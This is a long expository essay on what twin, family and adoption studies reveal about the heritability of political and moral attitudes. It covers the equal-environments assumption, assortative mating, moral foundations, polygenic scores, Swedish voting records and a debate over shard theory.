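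A noticeable effect of shared environment (C) is unusual in twin studies. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, describes an analysis of twins' answers to questions about traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, which found a clear genetic contribution and no sign of a shared-environment effect. It seems that children raised together may pick up some of the same politics without becoming any more alike in how outgoing or anxious they are.

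### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

The model depends on the *equal-environments assumption*, which is that identical twins' environments are no more alike, in ways that affect the attitude, than fraternal twins'. Critics of twin research have concentrated on this assumption. Parents may treat identical twins more alike, and identical twins may spend more time together as adults. Either would raise rMZ for non-genetic reasons, and the formula would double the increase and count it as A.

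To allow for this in the model, let k be how similar fraternal twins' shared environments are, compared with 1 for identical twins, so that rDZ = A/2 + kC. With the same correlations of 0.58 and 0.38, a modest violation of the equal-environments assumption (k = 0.8) would cut the heritability estimate, A, by almost a third, from 0.40 to 0.28, and raise C from 0.18 to 0.30. It would take a large violation to reduce A to zero, with k falling to 0.38/0.58, or about 0.66.

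Alford and colleagues review several tests of the assumption. Parents are often wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal. If twins become alike because their parents think they are identical, fraternal twins mistaken for identical should be as similar as true identical twins, but they aren't. These fraternal twins presumably also look very alike, so the result is some evidence against the idea that identical twins share opinions because people react to their looks in the same way. Martin and colleagues found in 1986 that twins who had more contact with each other were, if anything, slightly less similar in their attitudes.

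Twins raised in different homes provide another test. They have no shared home to make them alike, so if agencies place children at random, the correlation between identical twins raised apart is a direct estimate of A. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism, measured on a 28-item scale in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. If similar treatment at home had been inflating the usual estimates, one would expect this figure to be lower than the pooled 0.40, but it is higher.

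Adoption agencies don't place children at random, however, and two middle-class families in one region will have some politics in common. Alford and his co-authors reply that agencies usually don't know which kind of twins they are placing, so they can't choose more similar homes for the identical ones. This justifies comparing identical with fraternal twins raised apart, since similar placement would raise both correlations equally, but it doesn't justify estimating A directly from the identical twins alone. Separated twins also grow up in the same era and usually the same country, so the Minnesota figure doesn't show how far apart their opinions would be if one of them had grown up in Iran, for example.

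Alford and his co-authors also note that identical twins raised together are often less alike than identical twins raised apart. They suggest that twins who live together try to be different. If this happens with political attitudes, and more among identical than fraternal twins, the usual formula underestimates A.

### Couples who agree about politics

The formula also assumes that fraternal twins share exactly half of the relevant genetic differences. This holds only if their parents are no more alike in those genes than two people picked at random, but couples tend to agree about politics.

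Kandler and colleagues found that the mothers and fathers of the German twins they studied clearly resemble each other in authoritarianism and social dominance. They also cite a meta-analysis by Horwitz and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. In an earlier German study, the scores of twins' parents correlated at 0.45 for authoritarianism and 0.42 for social dominance.

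When two conservatives have children, both parents are likely to carry gene variants that incline people toward conservatism. A child who doesn't inherit such a variant from the father may well inherit a similar one from the mother, so siblings are more alike than usual. Identical twins already share all their genes, so this can't make them more alike. The parents' similarity therefore raises rDZ but not rMZ, which inflates the formula's estimate of the effect of shared environment.

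The size of the error depends on why couples agree. Suppose people choose partners by the attitude itself and have done so for generations, and call the correlation between spouses s. Fraternal twins then share not half of the relevant genetic differences but

g = ½(1 + sA)

and A = (rMZ − rDZ)/(1 − g). With s = 0.45 and the same twin correlations as before, g comes to about 0.62, A rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and C falls from 0.18 to 0.06. Most of the apparent effect of the shared environment has gone.

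| Assumption, with rMZ = 0.58 and rDZ = 0.38 | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal environments, parents no more alike than strangers | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Fraternal twins' shared environments only 0.8 as similar | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Spouses correlate at 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Both of these departures at once | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The two errors cancel out with these numbers, though there is no reason to expect that in general. A critic who corrects only one of them can move the estimate a long way up or down, depending on which one they choose. E stays at 0.42 in every case because it depends only on the correlation between identical twins.

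If s is 0.58, the same equation gives an A of 0.63 and a C of −0.05. A negative share is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Couples may grow more alike after they meet, or they may meet in places where most people already agree. Kandler and his co-authors suspect that many authoritarian couples match on religion and a traditional outlook rather than on authoritarianism itself. The correction in the table is too large to the extent that couples resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their genes.

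### Adding parents and siblings

Researchers can estimate these corrections from data if they also survey the twins' relatives. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone*, added parents and non-twin siblings in response to critics who objected to estimates from twins only. The German study by Kandler, Instinske and Bell has the same design. It covers 1,440 families from TwinLife, a survey that recruited twin families at random from population registers. In the study, 5,089 people answered four questions on each attitude.

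Each kind of relative helps to separate influences that the classical model lumps together. Fraternal twins and ordinary siblings are equally related, so if the twins are more alike, something about being the same age, or being twins, must be responsible. Comparing parents with each other shows how much couples agree. Comparing parents with children helps to show what parents pass on other than genes. The full model divides the variance into

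additive genes + non-additive genes + parental influence + twin-specific environment + sibling environment + individual environment + passive gene-environment correlation

though even this much data can't estimate every term at once, so the researchers had to set either the non-additive or the sibling term to zero.

*Non-additive* effects depend on combinations of gene variants. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share a quarter of one kind and essentially none of another. Such effects make the classical formula overstate the genetic share and understate C. *Passive gene-environment correlation* occurs because the same parents supply both the genes and the home. For example, a child who inherits a leaning towards obedience is also likely to grow up in a house with strict rules. This correlation makes both kinds of twins more alike by the same amount, so the classical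 model counts it as C, even though it wouldn't exist without genetic differences.

For authoritarianism, this passive correlation accounted for 17 per cent of the variance after correction for measurement error, close to the 16 per cent in the earlier German study. Parents also had a direct, non-genetic influence. For social dominance, both effects were negligible. The total genetic share was similar for the two attitudes, but individual experiences accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in social dominance and 14 per cent in authoritarianism. Kandler and his co-authors suggest that families have to agree about obedience and convention to live together, whereas opinions about how groups should rank matter mainly outside the home.

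The 14 per cent is much lower than the E of 0.42 in the pooled political data, and much of the difference may come from the correction for error. If authoritarianism could be measured perfectly, a figure of 14 per cent would mean that identical twins typically differ by only 37 per cent as much as two strangers. For social dominance, they would differ by 61 per cent as much. These corrections are large, however, because the questions on each trait agree only moderately with each other. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the four authoritarianism questions scored 0.59 and the four social dominance questions 0.50.

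### How attitudes change with age

Genes might influence political attitudes more once people leave home. A teenager has to live with her parents' politics, but at 25 she can choose her own friends and newspapers. An older study of people aged 9 to 75, described in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, is consistent with this. Before age 20, differences in conservatism were associated with age and seemed to come from the environment. Identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins only after 20.

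Kandler and his co-authors expected the same pattern. They compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, and preregistered the predictions that the genetic share would grow with age and the passive correlation would shrink. Neither changed significantly. For authoritarianism, the influence of the environment that only twins share was negligible at 15 but clearly present in the adults. The researchers suggest that twins start talking about politics more with each other and with common friends once they are old enough to vote. The three groups were born in different years, so the difference could also reflect the times they grew up in. The study may also have been too small to detect changes in the genetic share.

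If adult twins do influence each other, that could violate the equal-environments assumption. The German model assumes that identical and fraternal twins influence each other equally. If identical twins are closer and persuade each other more, some of their agreement will look like a genetic effect. The finding that frequent contact doesn't make twins more alike counts against this, but it dates from 1986 and is based on how often twins met, not whether they talked about politics.

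Following the same people over time avoids comparing different generations. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2024) is based on three surveys of Danish twins over ten years. Its abstract gives the sample as 2,471 twins, but Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, gives it as 2,471 pairs. Dolan reports that the twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered in 2009, 2012 and 2019. The surveys measured social ideology with questions on crime, homosexuality and national customs, and economic ideology with questions on taxes, inequality and social reforms.

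The researchers used a growth model, which estimated each person's starting point and direction of change from the three surveys. They then tested whether identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in each. Both genes and environment helped explain why people's views stayed stable, but they found only environmental influences on change. Changes in social ideology were linked to the shared environment, and changes in economic ideology to both shared and individual experiences.

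People's genes stay the same from one survey to the next, but they can still cause change, as they do at puberty, so this result wasn't guaranteed. Genes could have made some people drift to the right faster than others as they aged. The study found no sign of that, but three surveys give only a rough estimate of each person's direction, so it could have missed a small genetic effect. The importance of the *shared* environment is also odd, because most people in their thirties and forties presumably no longer live with their twin. An event that moved every Dane equally wouldn't show up as shared environment, because it wouldn't make one pair differ from another. The influence would have to reach both twins but not everyone else, like a common circle of friends or events in their home town.

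In *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues followed one Danish and one American group of twins for three to four years. Genes and individual experiences contributed to the stability of social ideology in both countries. Genes contributed to the stability of economic ideology only in the American group, whereas Rasmussen and his co-authors found a genetic contribution among Danes over ten years. The two studies share some authors and a country, so the disagreement suggests that estimates for economic views depend heavily on the period, the sample or the method.

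### The dispute over moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments grow out of at least five innate concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and sanctity. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of its leading proponents, uses it to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. If the theory is right, differences in how much each concern matters to people should be partly heritable and fairly stable.

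For *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2016), Kevin Smith and colleagues measured Australian twins' moral foundations around 2008 and again around 2010. The twins' scores changed substantially between the surveys, but those changes did little to predict changes in their politics. The researchers also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, called the design appropriate but the measurement hopeless. The first survey had only ten questions on moral foundations, two for each, compared with 23 on political ideology. Haidt's group had dropped three of the ten from its own questionnaire because they performed badly. He checked the ten questions using answers from 28,596 people. Agreement between questions averaged 0.53 on the same scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the full 30-question version. The average correlation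 with political ideology was 0.29, compared with 0.45 for the full version.

Smith's team had defended the short version by showing that its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with those from a 20-question version. But the longer version included all the short version's questions, so some correlation was inevitable. Haidt illustrated this with four columns of random digits, where the average of the first two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. He compared the study to using two drawings by his eight-year-old son to judge whether one mountain had moved, while using photographs to judge the mountain next to it.

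Random error lowers heritability estimates because it roughly multiplies both twin correlations by the questionnaire's reliability. If the true correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.38 for fraternal twins, and the reliability were 0.53, researchers would see 0.31 and 0.20, and A would come out at about 0.21 instead of 0.40. With the 20-question version, which had a reliability of 0.71 in Haidt's data, A would be about 0.28. Unreliable measurement could therefore cut the heritability estimate by about half, and in a modest sample what remained might not reach statistical significance.

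Two of the original researchers later reanalysed the data in ways designed to inflate heritability, such as removing questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) report heritability estimates of at most 0.12 to 0.14 for the ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 for the 20-question version, and models with no genetic influence fitted just as well. Dividing by Haidt's reliabilities raises these estimates to about 0.25 and 0.33. Haidt is therefore right that the questionnaire understated heritability, but because the reanalysis was designed to favour the theory, the corrected figures are more likely to be too high than too low. His reliabilities also come from a different group of people.

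Zakharin and Bates (2022) had more success with two independent twin studies, with 2,020 participants in total. They used a model that estimates the heritability of factors common to several questions, which keeps much of the error in individual questions out of the result. They found significant heritability for the theory's two broad moral factors, which are *individualising* concerns (harm and fairness), which protect individuals, and *binding* concerns (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which hold groups together.

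Heritable broad factors support the theory less strongly than five separate heritable foundations would. The questionnaire may not measure five separate things. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates) tested its structure on 11,496 people and found that the five-factor models fitted poorly. Harm and fairness each remained a single factor, but the binding concerns split into five. It is reasonable to believe that genes affect how much people care about protecting individuals or holding groups together, but the evidence does not yet show that each foundation has genes of its own.

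Haidt expects only a loose connection between moral foundations and opinions. He compares opinions to a house that its owners can remodel without touching the foundations, and says that life experiences and stories shape people's moral and political identities. If he is right, even highly heritable foundations would not determine a person's opinions.

### Moral dilemmas and utilitarian leanings

Smith and Hatemi's main result was that another way of measuring morality does reveal heritable differences. They gave twins moral dilemmas used to study dual-process theory, in which quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. The twins' judgments showed consistent and significant heritability. The same researchers had found little heritability in moral foundations, which makes it hard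 to argue that they were biased toward a genetic result.

Timothy Bates, who co-wrote the two moral foundations papers, asked twins about their moral principles more directly. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in his Australian sample completed a scale measuring how far they lean towards *utilitarianism*, the view that the right action is whatever produces the most well-being overall. The scale contrasts this with the view, associated with Kant, that some duties hold whatever the consequences. The overall leaning was 52 per cent heritable, and growing up in the same home made little difference.

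The scale has two parts. *Impartial beneficence*, a commitment to everyone's well-being without favouring one's own family or group, had a heritability of 58 per cent. *Instrumental harm*, a willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, had a heritability of 42 per cent. With the shared-environment component (C) near zero, a heritability of 58 per cent implies that identical twins correlate at about 0.58, as they do in the pooled political data. Fraternal twins, however, would correlate at about 0.29, compared with 0.38 in the political data. Parents may discuss politics more often than how much strangers' welfare should count relative to relatives', which would give twins more shared experience of politics. Non-additive genetic effects could also hide some influence of the home.

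The genetic influences on the two parts were largely independent, so genes that incline someone to care about distant strangers do little to make her more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Smith and Hatemi note research showing that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are largely unrelated to their other utilitarian beliefs. The dilemmas therefore probably measure how people feel about doing harm, and the heritability of those answers provides little evidence about whether concern for strangers is heritable.

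## What heritability says about reward circuitry

Pooled twin studies put the heritability of political attitudes at about 0.40. Heritability concerns why people differ from one another, so this figure doesn't mean that innate circuitry sets 40 per cent of a person's politics. Something that everyone has can't explain a difference between people, however important it is. Byrnes gives the example of arms in his essay *Heritability*. Genes build people's arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two have presumably had an accident. Divorce is heritable, although no gene directly produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* says that the methods for estimating heritability give no information about what causes a trait to develop in an individual.

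### Two toy populations

Take the two towns again, one where adults praise candour and one where they praise deference. Let w be the strength of a child's innate liking for approval, and let p be what the adults praise, +1 for candour and −1 for deference. Suppose the child's adult attachment to candour is

v = w × p

so that a positive v means she prizes candour and a negative v means she prizes deference.

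In the first population, every child has w = 1, and half of the families live in each town. Half of the adults end up with v = 1 and half with v = −1. The variance is 1, and all of it comes from the towns, so heritability is zero. A twin study would correctly find A = 0 and C = 1, because both identical and fraternal twins always agree. Yet without the reward (w = 0 for every child), nobody in either town would come to care about candour or deference.

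In the second population, everyone lives in the candid town, and genes make w vary slightly around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Chance events also shift v slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The genetic variance is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the chance variance is 0.01² = 0.0001, so heritability is 0.0025/0.0026, or about 0.96. But everyone prizes candour to almost the same degree, and they all learned to prize it from the town. If they had all grown up in the other town, the average v would have been −1 instead of 1, a change of 40 times the standard deviation of w. Heritability would still have been about 0.96.

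Raising the standard deviation of the chance events to about 0.06 gives the same population a heritability of 0.40. Each person still prizes candour because she likes approval and her neighbours praise candour, so it makes no sense to say that her liking for approval now supplies 40 per cent of her candour.

If half of the second population's families live in each town, a stronger liking for approval makes people more candid in one town and more deferential in the other, so w doesn't predict v at all across the whole population. The effect of a gene here depends on the surroundings, which geneticists call *gene-environment interaction*. The usual twin formula gives an A of about 0.0025, which is still too high because the formula counts interactions between genes and the shared environment as genetic. The same inherited differences in reward have produced heritabilities of 0.96 and almost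 zero.

### Turkheimer's objection

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer argues that heritability is a property of a trait in a given population, not of the trait itself. He thinks people forget this as soon as they have heard it. Asking how much income varies makes sense only for a particular population at a particular time, such as the United States in 2025. Heritability is a ratio of two variances, and both depend on the population in this way. There is therefore no true heritability of conservatism for better studies to find, and there are no true environmental shares either.

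The estimates also depend on the method. Turkheimer recalls that twin studies used to give heritabilities of 0.6 or higher for most traits, whereas methods that compare the DNA of members of the same family give an average of around 0.3. He has never expected heritability to be zero. He cares more about what he calls the mechanism gap, which is that scientists know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour. He doubts they ever will.

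Byrnes thinks Turkheimer is too pessimistic about the prospects for finding mechanisms, though Turkheimer could still be right about the numbers. Identical twins who grow up in different cities still turn out noticeably alike, which would be odd if the route from genes to behaviour were hopelessly complicated.

### Routes from genes to attitudes

Genes may act by changing the weights on innate rewards, as in the second toy population, and Byrnes thinks this is a major mechanism. He imagines a woman whose innate rewards would make authoritarian arguments appealing to her, though he says he doesn't know what kind of reward function would do that.

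The evidence for this route is thin. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that people's general leanings on authority and inequality share genetic influences with trust and altruism. Shared social drives could explain this, but so could trusting people finding some policies more sensible. Genome-wide studies haven't helped much. The review *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* reports that research on risk-taking in more than a million people found no sign that previously suspected genes were especially important. A score built from all the variants predicted only about 0.8 per cent of the variance in one risky behaviour, the number of sexual partners. Thousands of tiny genetic effects on reward could still add up, but nobody has traced them.

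Genes might also influence ideology through personality. *Great minds think different* summarises Haidt's version of this idea, in which genes give children different traits, which lead them along different paths in life to different ideologies. If so, a teenager who becomes more open to new experiences should also tend to become more socially liberal. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood and found no link between these changes. Openness and liberal views were correlated, but the correlation seemed to have originated earlier in life.

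Cognitive ability is a better-studied route. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 300 biological and adoptive families recruited in Minnesota. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. Most also gave DNA, from which the researchers calculated *polygenic scores*. A polygenic score adds up many common DNA variants, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with a trait, such as years of education, in a much larger group of people.

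Having the parents' DNA makes the design unusually strong. A child's polygenic score is the average of her parents' scores plus a random deviation, because she inherits a random half of each parent's variants. If two children's parents have the same average score but the children's own scores differ, that difference is effectively random, so it can't be a side effect of the homes they grew up in. For adopted children, random placement similarly keeps genes from being correlated with the home. Agencies seem to have placed the children from South Korea more or less at random. There were signs of selective placement among the European adoptees, but allowing for it barely changed the results.

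Edwards and colleagues measured how left-wing a person is by combining scales for authoritarianism, egalitarianism, social liberalism and fiscal conservatism. The effects below are in standard deviations of this combined measure.

| Predictor (one standard deviation higher) | Shift to the left |
|---|---|
| Measured IQ | 0.35 |
| Measured IQ, comparing siblings in the same family | 0.26 |
| Polygenic score for education | 0.18 |
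| The same score, controlling for the parents' average score | 0.19 |
| The same, also controlling for the person's own education and income | 0.12 (not significant) |

Controlling for the parents' scores hardly changed the effect of the child's own score, so the genetic link isn't just a result of growing up with well-educated parents. Some of it may work through the child's own schooling and income, but the sample was too small to estimate how much. The effect of 0.18 is modest and accounts for about 3 per cent (0.18²) of the variance in political views.

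The researchers also used a polygenic score for cognitive performance to estimate the effect of genetic differences in IQ on political views. They got 0.54, which is probably too high. If the true effect were 0.30, the study would have had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, and significant estimates from such studies tend to be exaggerated. The variants might also affect political views through something other than IQ, such as openness. And if clever people tend to marry liberals, variants for cleverness and liberalism will end up in the same children even if neither trait affects the other.

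If Edwards and colleagues are right, though, part of the heritability of political views has little to do with reward. Cognitive ability mostly belongs to L, the learner's architecture. Genetic differences could therefore lead two people with the same innate rewards to disagree about obedience, because one of them learned more from the same experiences or reasoned about them differently.

Genes can also act through other people. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society in which families neglect red-haired children and schools discriminate against them. The children would probably do badly on IQ tests, and genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ. If the children also grew up to distrust authority, that distrust would be heritable even though they had inherited no difference in reward circuitry or ability. A twin study would count it as additive genetic variance (A),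 which is correct by the definition of heritability.

People also choose surroundings that match their inherited traits, as *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* points out. This gene-environment correlation can turn a small inherited difference into a large difference in experience. A young man who slightly prefers quiet company may move to a village and absorb its politics, and his identical twin is likely to do something similar.

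Only the route through reward weights has to begin in the reward circuitry, and no one has measured how much of the total it contributes. A heritability of 0.40 therefore means that inherited differences in reward explain at most about 40% of the differences between people in that population.

### Miller's critique of shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks heritable values are a serious problem for shard theory. In his 2022 critique, he calls it a relatively "blank slate" theory, because it says people start with a few crude drives, presumably the same in everyone, and learn the rest. If that were right, he argues, differences in values should come from upbringing and culture. Instead, almost every human trait that researchers can measure reliably is heritable, and growing up in the same home usually has little effect. Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies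 covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49.

He also notes that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He argues that heritability should instead fall as people grow up if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then takes over. He adds that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, which he thinks contradicts the assumption that its circuits start out mostly random.

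Pope replied that he had never assumed everyone has the same reward circuitry. Breeders have tamed foxes through selective breeding, which he takes as a sign that innate rewards vary a good deal between foxes, and he expects the same of people. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He also thinks we should expect heritability to rise with age in a reinforcement learner. An untrained artificial agent acts at random, so its reward function has no influence on its behavior at first, but gains influence as training goes on. Byrnes made a similar point with his imaginary authoritarian. As a sheltered child, she might never hear an authoritarian argument, so her inherited leaning would show only when she was older.

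Byrnes and Pope both said that Miller had misread the word "random" in descriptions of the cortex. It applies only to the fine wiring, so genes can still influence the layout of the cortex and how well each part learns without specifying any opinions.

Another participant in the discussion objected that Miller had counted the effects of a common culture as part of the shared environment. Twin studies usually take place within one culture, so its effects don't appear in C or anywhere else. In the second toy population, a twin study would find no effect of the shared environment, even though the town taught everyone to value candour.

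Miller would have refuted shard theory if it required identical reward circuitry, but it doesn't. Learned values can be heritable, as they are in the second toy population. However, Pope said that shard theory makes no strong prediction about how heritable values should be and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, moderate heritability is not evidence for shard theory either.

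### Byrnes on why upbringing leaves so little trace

Twin and adoption studies generally find that parents don't have a large and lasting influence on their children's personalities. This can seem to conflict with the idea that children learn their values from reward, since parents hand out much of the praise and punishment. Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that reinforcement learning should lead us to expect this result, and that people find it surprising because they make two mistakes.

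One mistake is to think that parents control the reward. They control some of what happens to the child, but the child's own brain decides how rewarding it is. A parent can praise obedience perhaps a few times a day, often without knowing what the child was thinking, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. If the child finds defiant thoughts enjoyable, on the other hand, the reward arrives at exactly the right moment, and it might do so 3,000 times a day. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

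Learning also continues after childhood. Byrnes thinks people keep learning whatever suits their innate rewards in their present surroundings. A boy may learn to be deferential at home because it keeps the peace. If he enjoys arguing, he will probably find that out later, as he changes jobs, makes friends and falls in love. Byrnes points to how quickly Americans changed their minds about gay marriage, which would be hard to explain if people's views were fixed in childhood.

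How much of childhood's influence survives depends on the speed of this relearning, which Byrnes doesn't estimate. Suppose each year away from home closes a tenth of the gap between the values a person learned there and the ones that suit her adult life. After 20 years, 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of the gap is left. If each year closes only a hundredth of the gap, 82 per cent is left, and her parents have had a lasting influence. One reader of the essay had a related worry that there are so many ways to live that a lifetime may be too short for people to move far from where they started.

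Byrnes accepts that some traits acquired in childhood last into adulthood, such as regional accents and some phobias. In *Heritability* he adds religious affiliation and loyalty to a political party, and he limits the argument to fairly ordinary homes, excluding severe neglect and grinding poverty. He also thinks parents can have a lasting effect by introducing children to things they might never otherwise encounter. His example is Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. About one American in 100,000 lives there, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult. By contrast, everyone has tried being dishonest or vain by adulthood and knows whether it suits them.

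With so many exceptions, the explanation could fit almost any result unless Byrnes says in advance which values should last. He can do so using the contrast between Churubusco and dishonesty. If he is right, parents will have little lasting influence on ways of behaving that everyone gets to try, and more on ones that few people come across. It would count against the explanation if adoptees in their thirties still resembled their adoptive parents as closely as they did at 15 in some everyday matter, such as how much they value obedience. It would also count against it if heritability didn't rise once people left home and could try other ways of living.

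Evidence from German twin families poses some problems for Byrnes's view. Kandler and colleagues found that people differed more from one another in authoritarianism and social dominance at older ages, as expected if they were drifting towards whatever suited them. But the genetic share of this variation didn't grow significantly between 15 and 27, and parents had a direct, non-genetic influence on authoritarianism, even though everyone has had plenty of chances to try both obeying and disobeying. Byrnes could reply that 27 is too young, since many of the oldest twins had been away from home for only a few years.

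## Adoption studies of political attitudes and behaviour

Adoptees in their thirties are a better test than 27-year-old twins of whether parents have a lasting influence on their children's politics, because they have lived away from home longer and inherited no genes from the parents who raised them.

The shared-environment estimate (C) in a twin study doesn't separate parents' influence from that of school or the neighbourhood. Adoption studies can isolate parents' influence, because one couple supplies the child's genes and another raises her. Researchers call genes and conditions in the womb, which come from the birth parents, *pre-birth* factors, and the influences of the adoptive home *post-birth* factors. Like heritability, the pre-birth effect is only a rough upper limit on how much inherited reward circuitry contributes.

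### Comparing adoptive and biological families

Many adoption projects have no information about birth parents. Researchers can still estimate the pre-birth effect by comparing adoptive families with families in which parents bring up their own children. They fit the equation

child = b₀ + b₁·Bio + b₂·parents + b₃·(Bio × parents) + error

where "parents" is the average score of the two people who brought the child up, and Bio is 1 for a biological child and 0 for an adopted one. For adopted children, both terms containing Bio vanish. b₂ is then how much higher an adopted child scores, on average, for each extra point her parents score, which is the post-birth effect. For biological children the slope is b₂ + b₃, so b₃ is the extra resemblance that comes with being related, and estimates the pre-birth effect.

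Suppose people rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10, and the fitted values are b₀ = 4.5, b₁ = −1, b₂ = 0.1 and b₃ = 0.2. The equation then predicts these scores:

| Parents' average score | Adopted child | Biological child |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

When parents score 8 rather than 2, an adopted child's score is 0.6 higher and a biological child's is 1.8 higher. Upbringing therefore accounts for a third of the resemblance between parents and their biological children. The value of b₁ means only that biological children would score a point lower than adopted children if their parents scored 0, not that they care less about obedience.

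These coefficients are on a different scale from the shares in a twin study. A child's genes are on average midway between her parents', so if genetic effects simply add up, b₃ is also a rough estimate of heritability, here 0.2. But b₂ must be squared before it can be compared with C, which is a share of variance. If spouses are no more alike than strangers, the variance of couples' average scores is half that of individuals' scores, so the parents' influence contributes 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005 to C. Even if spouses always agreed, it would contribute only 0.01. Parents' influence can thus account for a third of the family resemblance in an attitude even when a twin study finds almost no effect of the shared environment.

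### Seven attitudes in Minnesota

Between 1998 and 2004, researchers in Minnesota recruited adoptive families from the records of large adoption agencies and biological families from state birth records. Each family had two children, and the children's average age was about 15. The adopted children had all joined their families before the age of two, at an average age of 4.7 months, and many came from abroad.

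*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby et al., 2021) followed up 394 of these families when the children were over 30. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, parents and children completed scales of political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism. The researchers used the resemblance between relatives to separate genetic from non-genetic transmission for both mothers and fathers. They found significant evidence of both kinds of transmission from both parents for most of the seven attitudes. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and effects of the parental environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

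Parents' influence therefore persisted into their children's thirties. Byrnes can explain some of this, because he already lists party loyalty among the things people keep from childhood, and calling oneself liberal or conservative may work similarly. Egalitarianism is harder for him to explain, because almost everyone has tried both giving and taking orders by 30. But he predicts only that parents' influence fades, not that it disappears by a certain age, and a survey of people in their thirties can't measure how much stronger the influence was at 15.

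The result for egalitarianism also fits poorly with the German twin study, in which parents directly influenced authoritarianism but had almost no direct influence on social dominance, which is roughly the opposite of egalitarianism. The results may differ because the German twins were younger and answered different questions, or because either study ranked the attitudes wrongly by chance. It is too early to theorize about which attitudes parents influence most.

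The large genetic effect on religiousness is compatible with religion running in families, because how religious people are is a separate matter from which religion they follow. A baby from South Korea adopted by a Lutheran family may grow up devout or indifferent partly because of her genes, but if she is devout, she will probably be Lutheran like her adoptive family.

### Voting in Sweden

Political scientists have also studied far larger groups of adoptees using Swedish government records, which identify both birth and adoptive parents and show who voted or stood for office. These records avoid the unreliability of questionnaires, but voting reveals less about a person's final values than their attitudes do. Two people who vote in every election may want opposite outcomes, and they may vote for different reasons, such as a sense of duty or a spouse who is going anyway.

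With information on both couples, researchers can estimate the two effects directly:

child = a₀ + a₁·birth parents + a₂·adoptive parents + error

Here a₁ is the pre-birth effect and a₂ the post-birth effect. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, used this approach to study turnout in the 2010 general election. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The two effects were about equal, even though the adoptees were around 40 and most knew nothing about their birth parents. The effects were not additive, because the adoptive home made more difference to people whose birth mothers didn't vote. People with a strong inherited inclination to vote may depend less on the example set at home.

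A larger study found a bigger role for upbringing. *Like parent, like child*, a post on The Journal of Politics Blog by Oskarsson, Ahlskog, Dawes and Lindgren, summarises their 2022 analysis of more than four million parent-child pairs. People whose parents had voted in previous elections were 23 percentage points more likely to vote. Among more than 10,000 adoptees, pre-birth factors explained a third of the resemblance to parents and post-birth factors two-thirds. If the same split holds for everyone, about 8 of the 23 points come from pre-birth factors and 15 from upbringing.

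The split between pre-birth and post-birth factors depended heavily on people's circumstances. Post-birth factors accounted for all of the resemblance among 18-year-olds living with parents who always voted or always abstained. Pre-birth factors accounted for all of it among 50-year-olds who had left home and whose parents had voted inconsistently. These groups differ in age, living situation and the consistency of their parents' voting, so the contrast can't be attributed to age alone. Still, post-birth effects were largest at 18 and pre-birth effects at 50, as Byrnes's account of lifelong learning predicts. This pattern may also help explain why the earlier study, whose adoptees were around 40, found a more even split.

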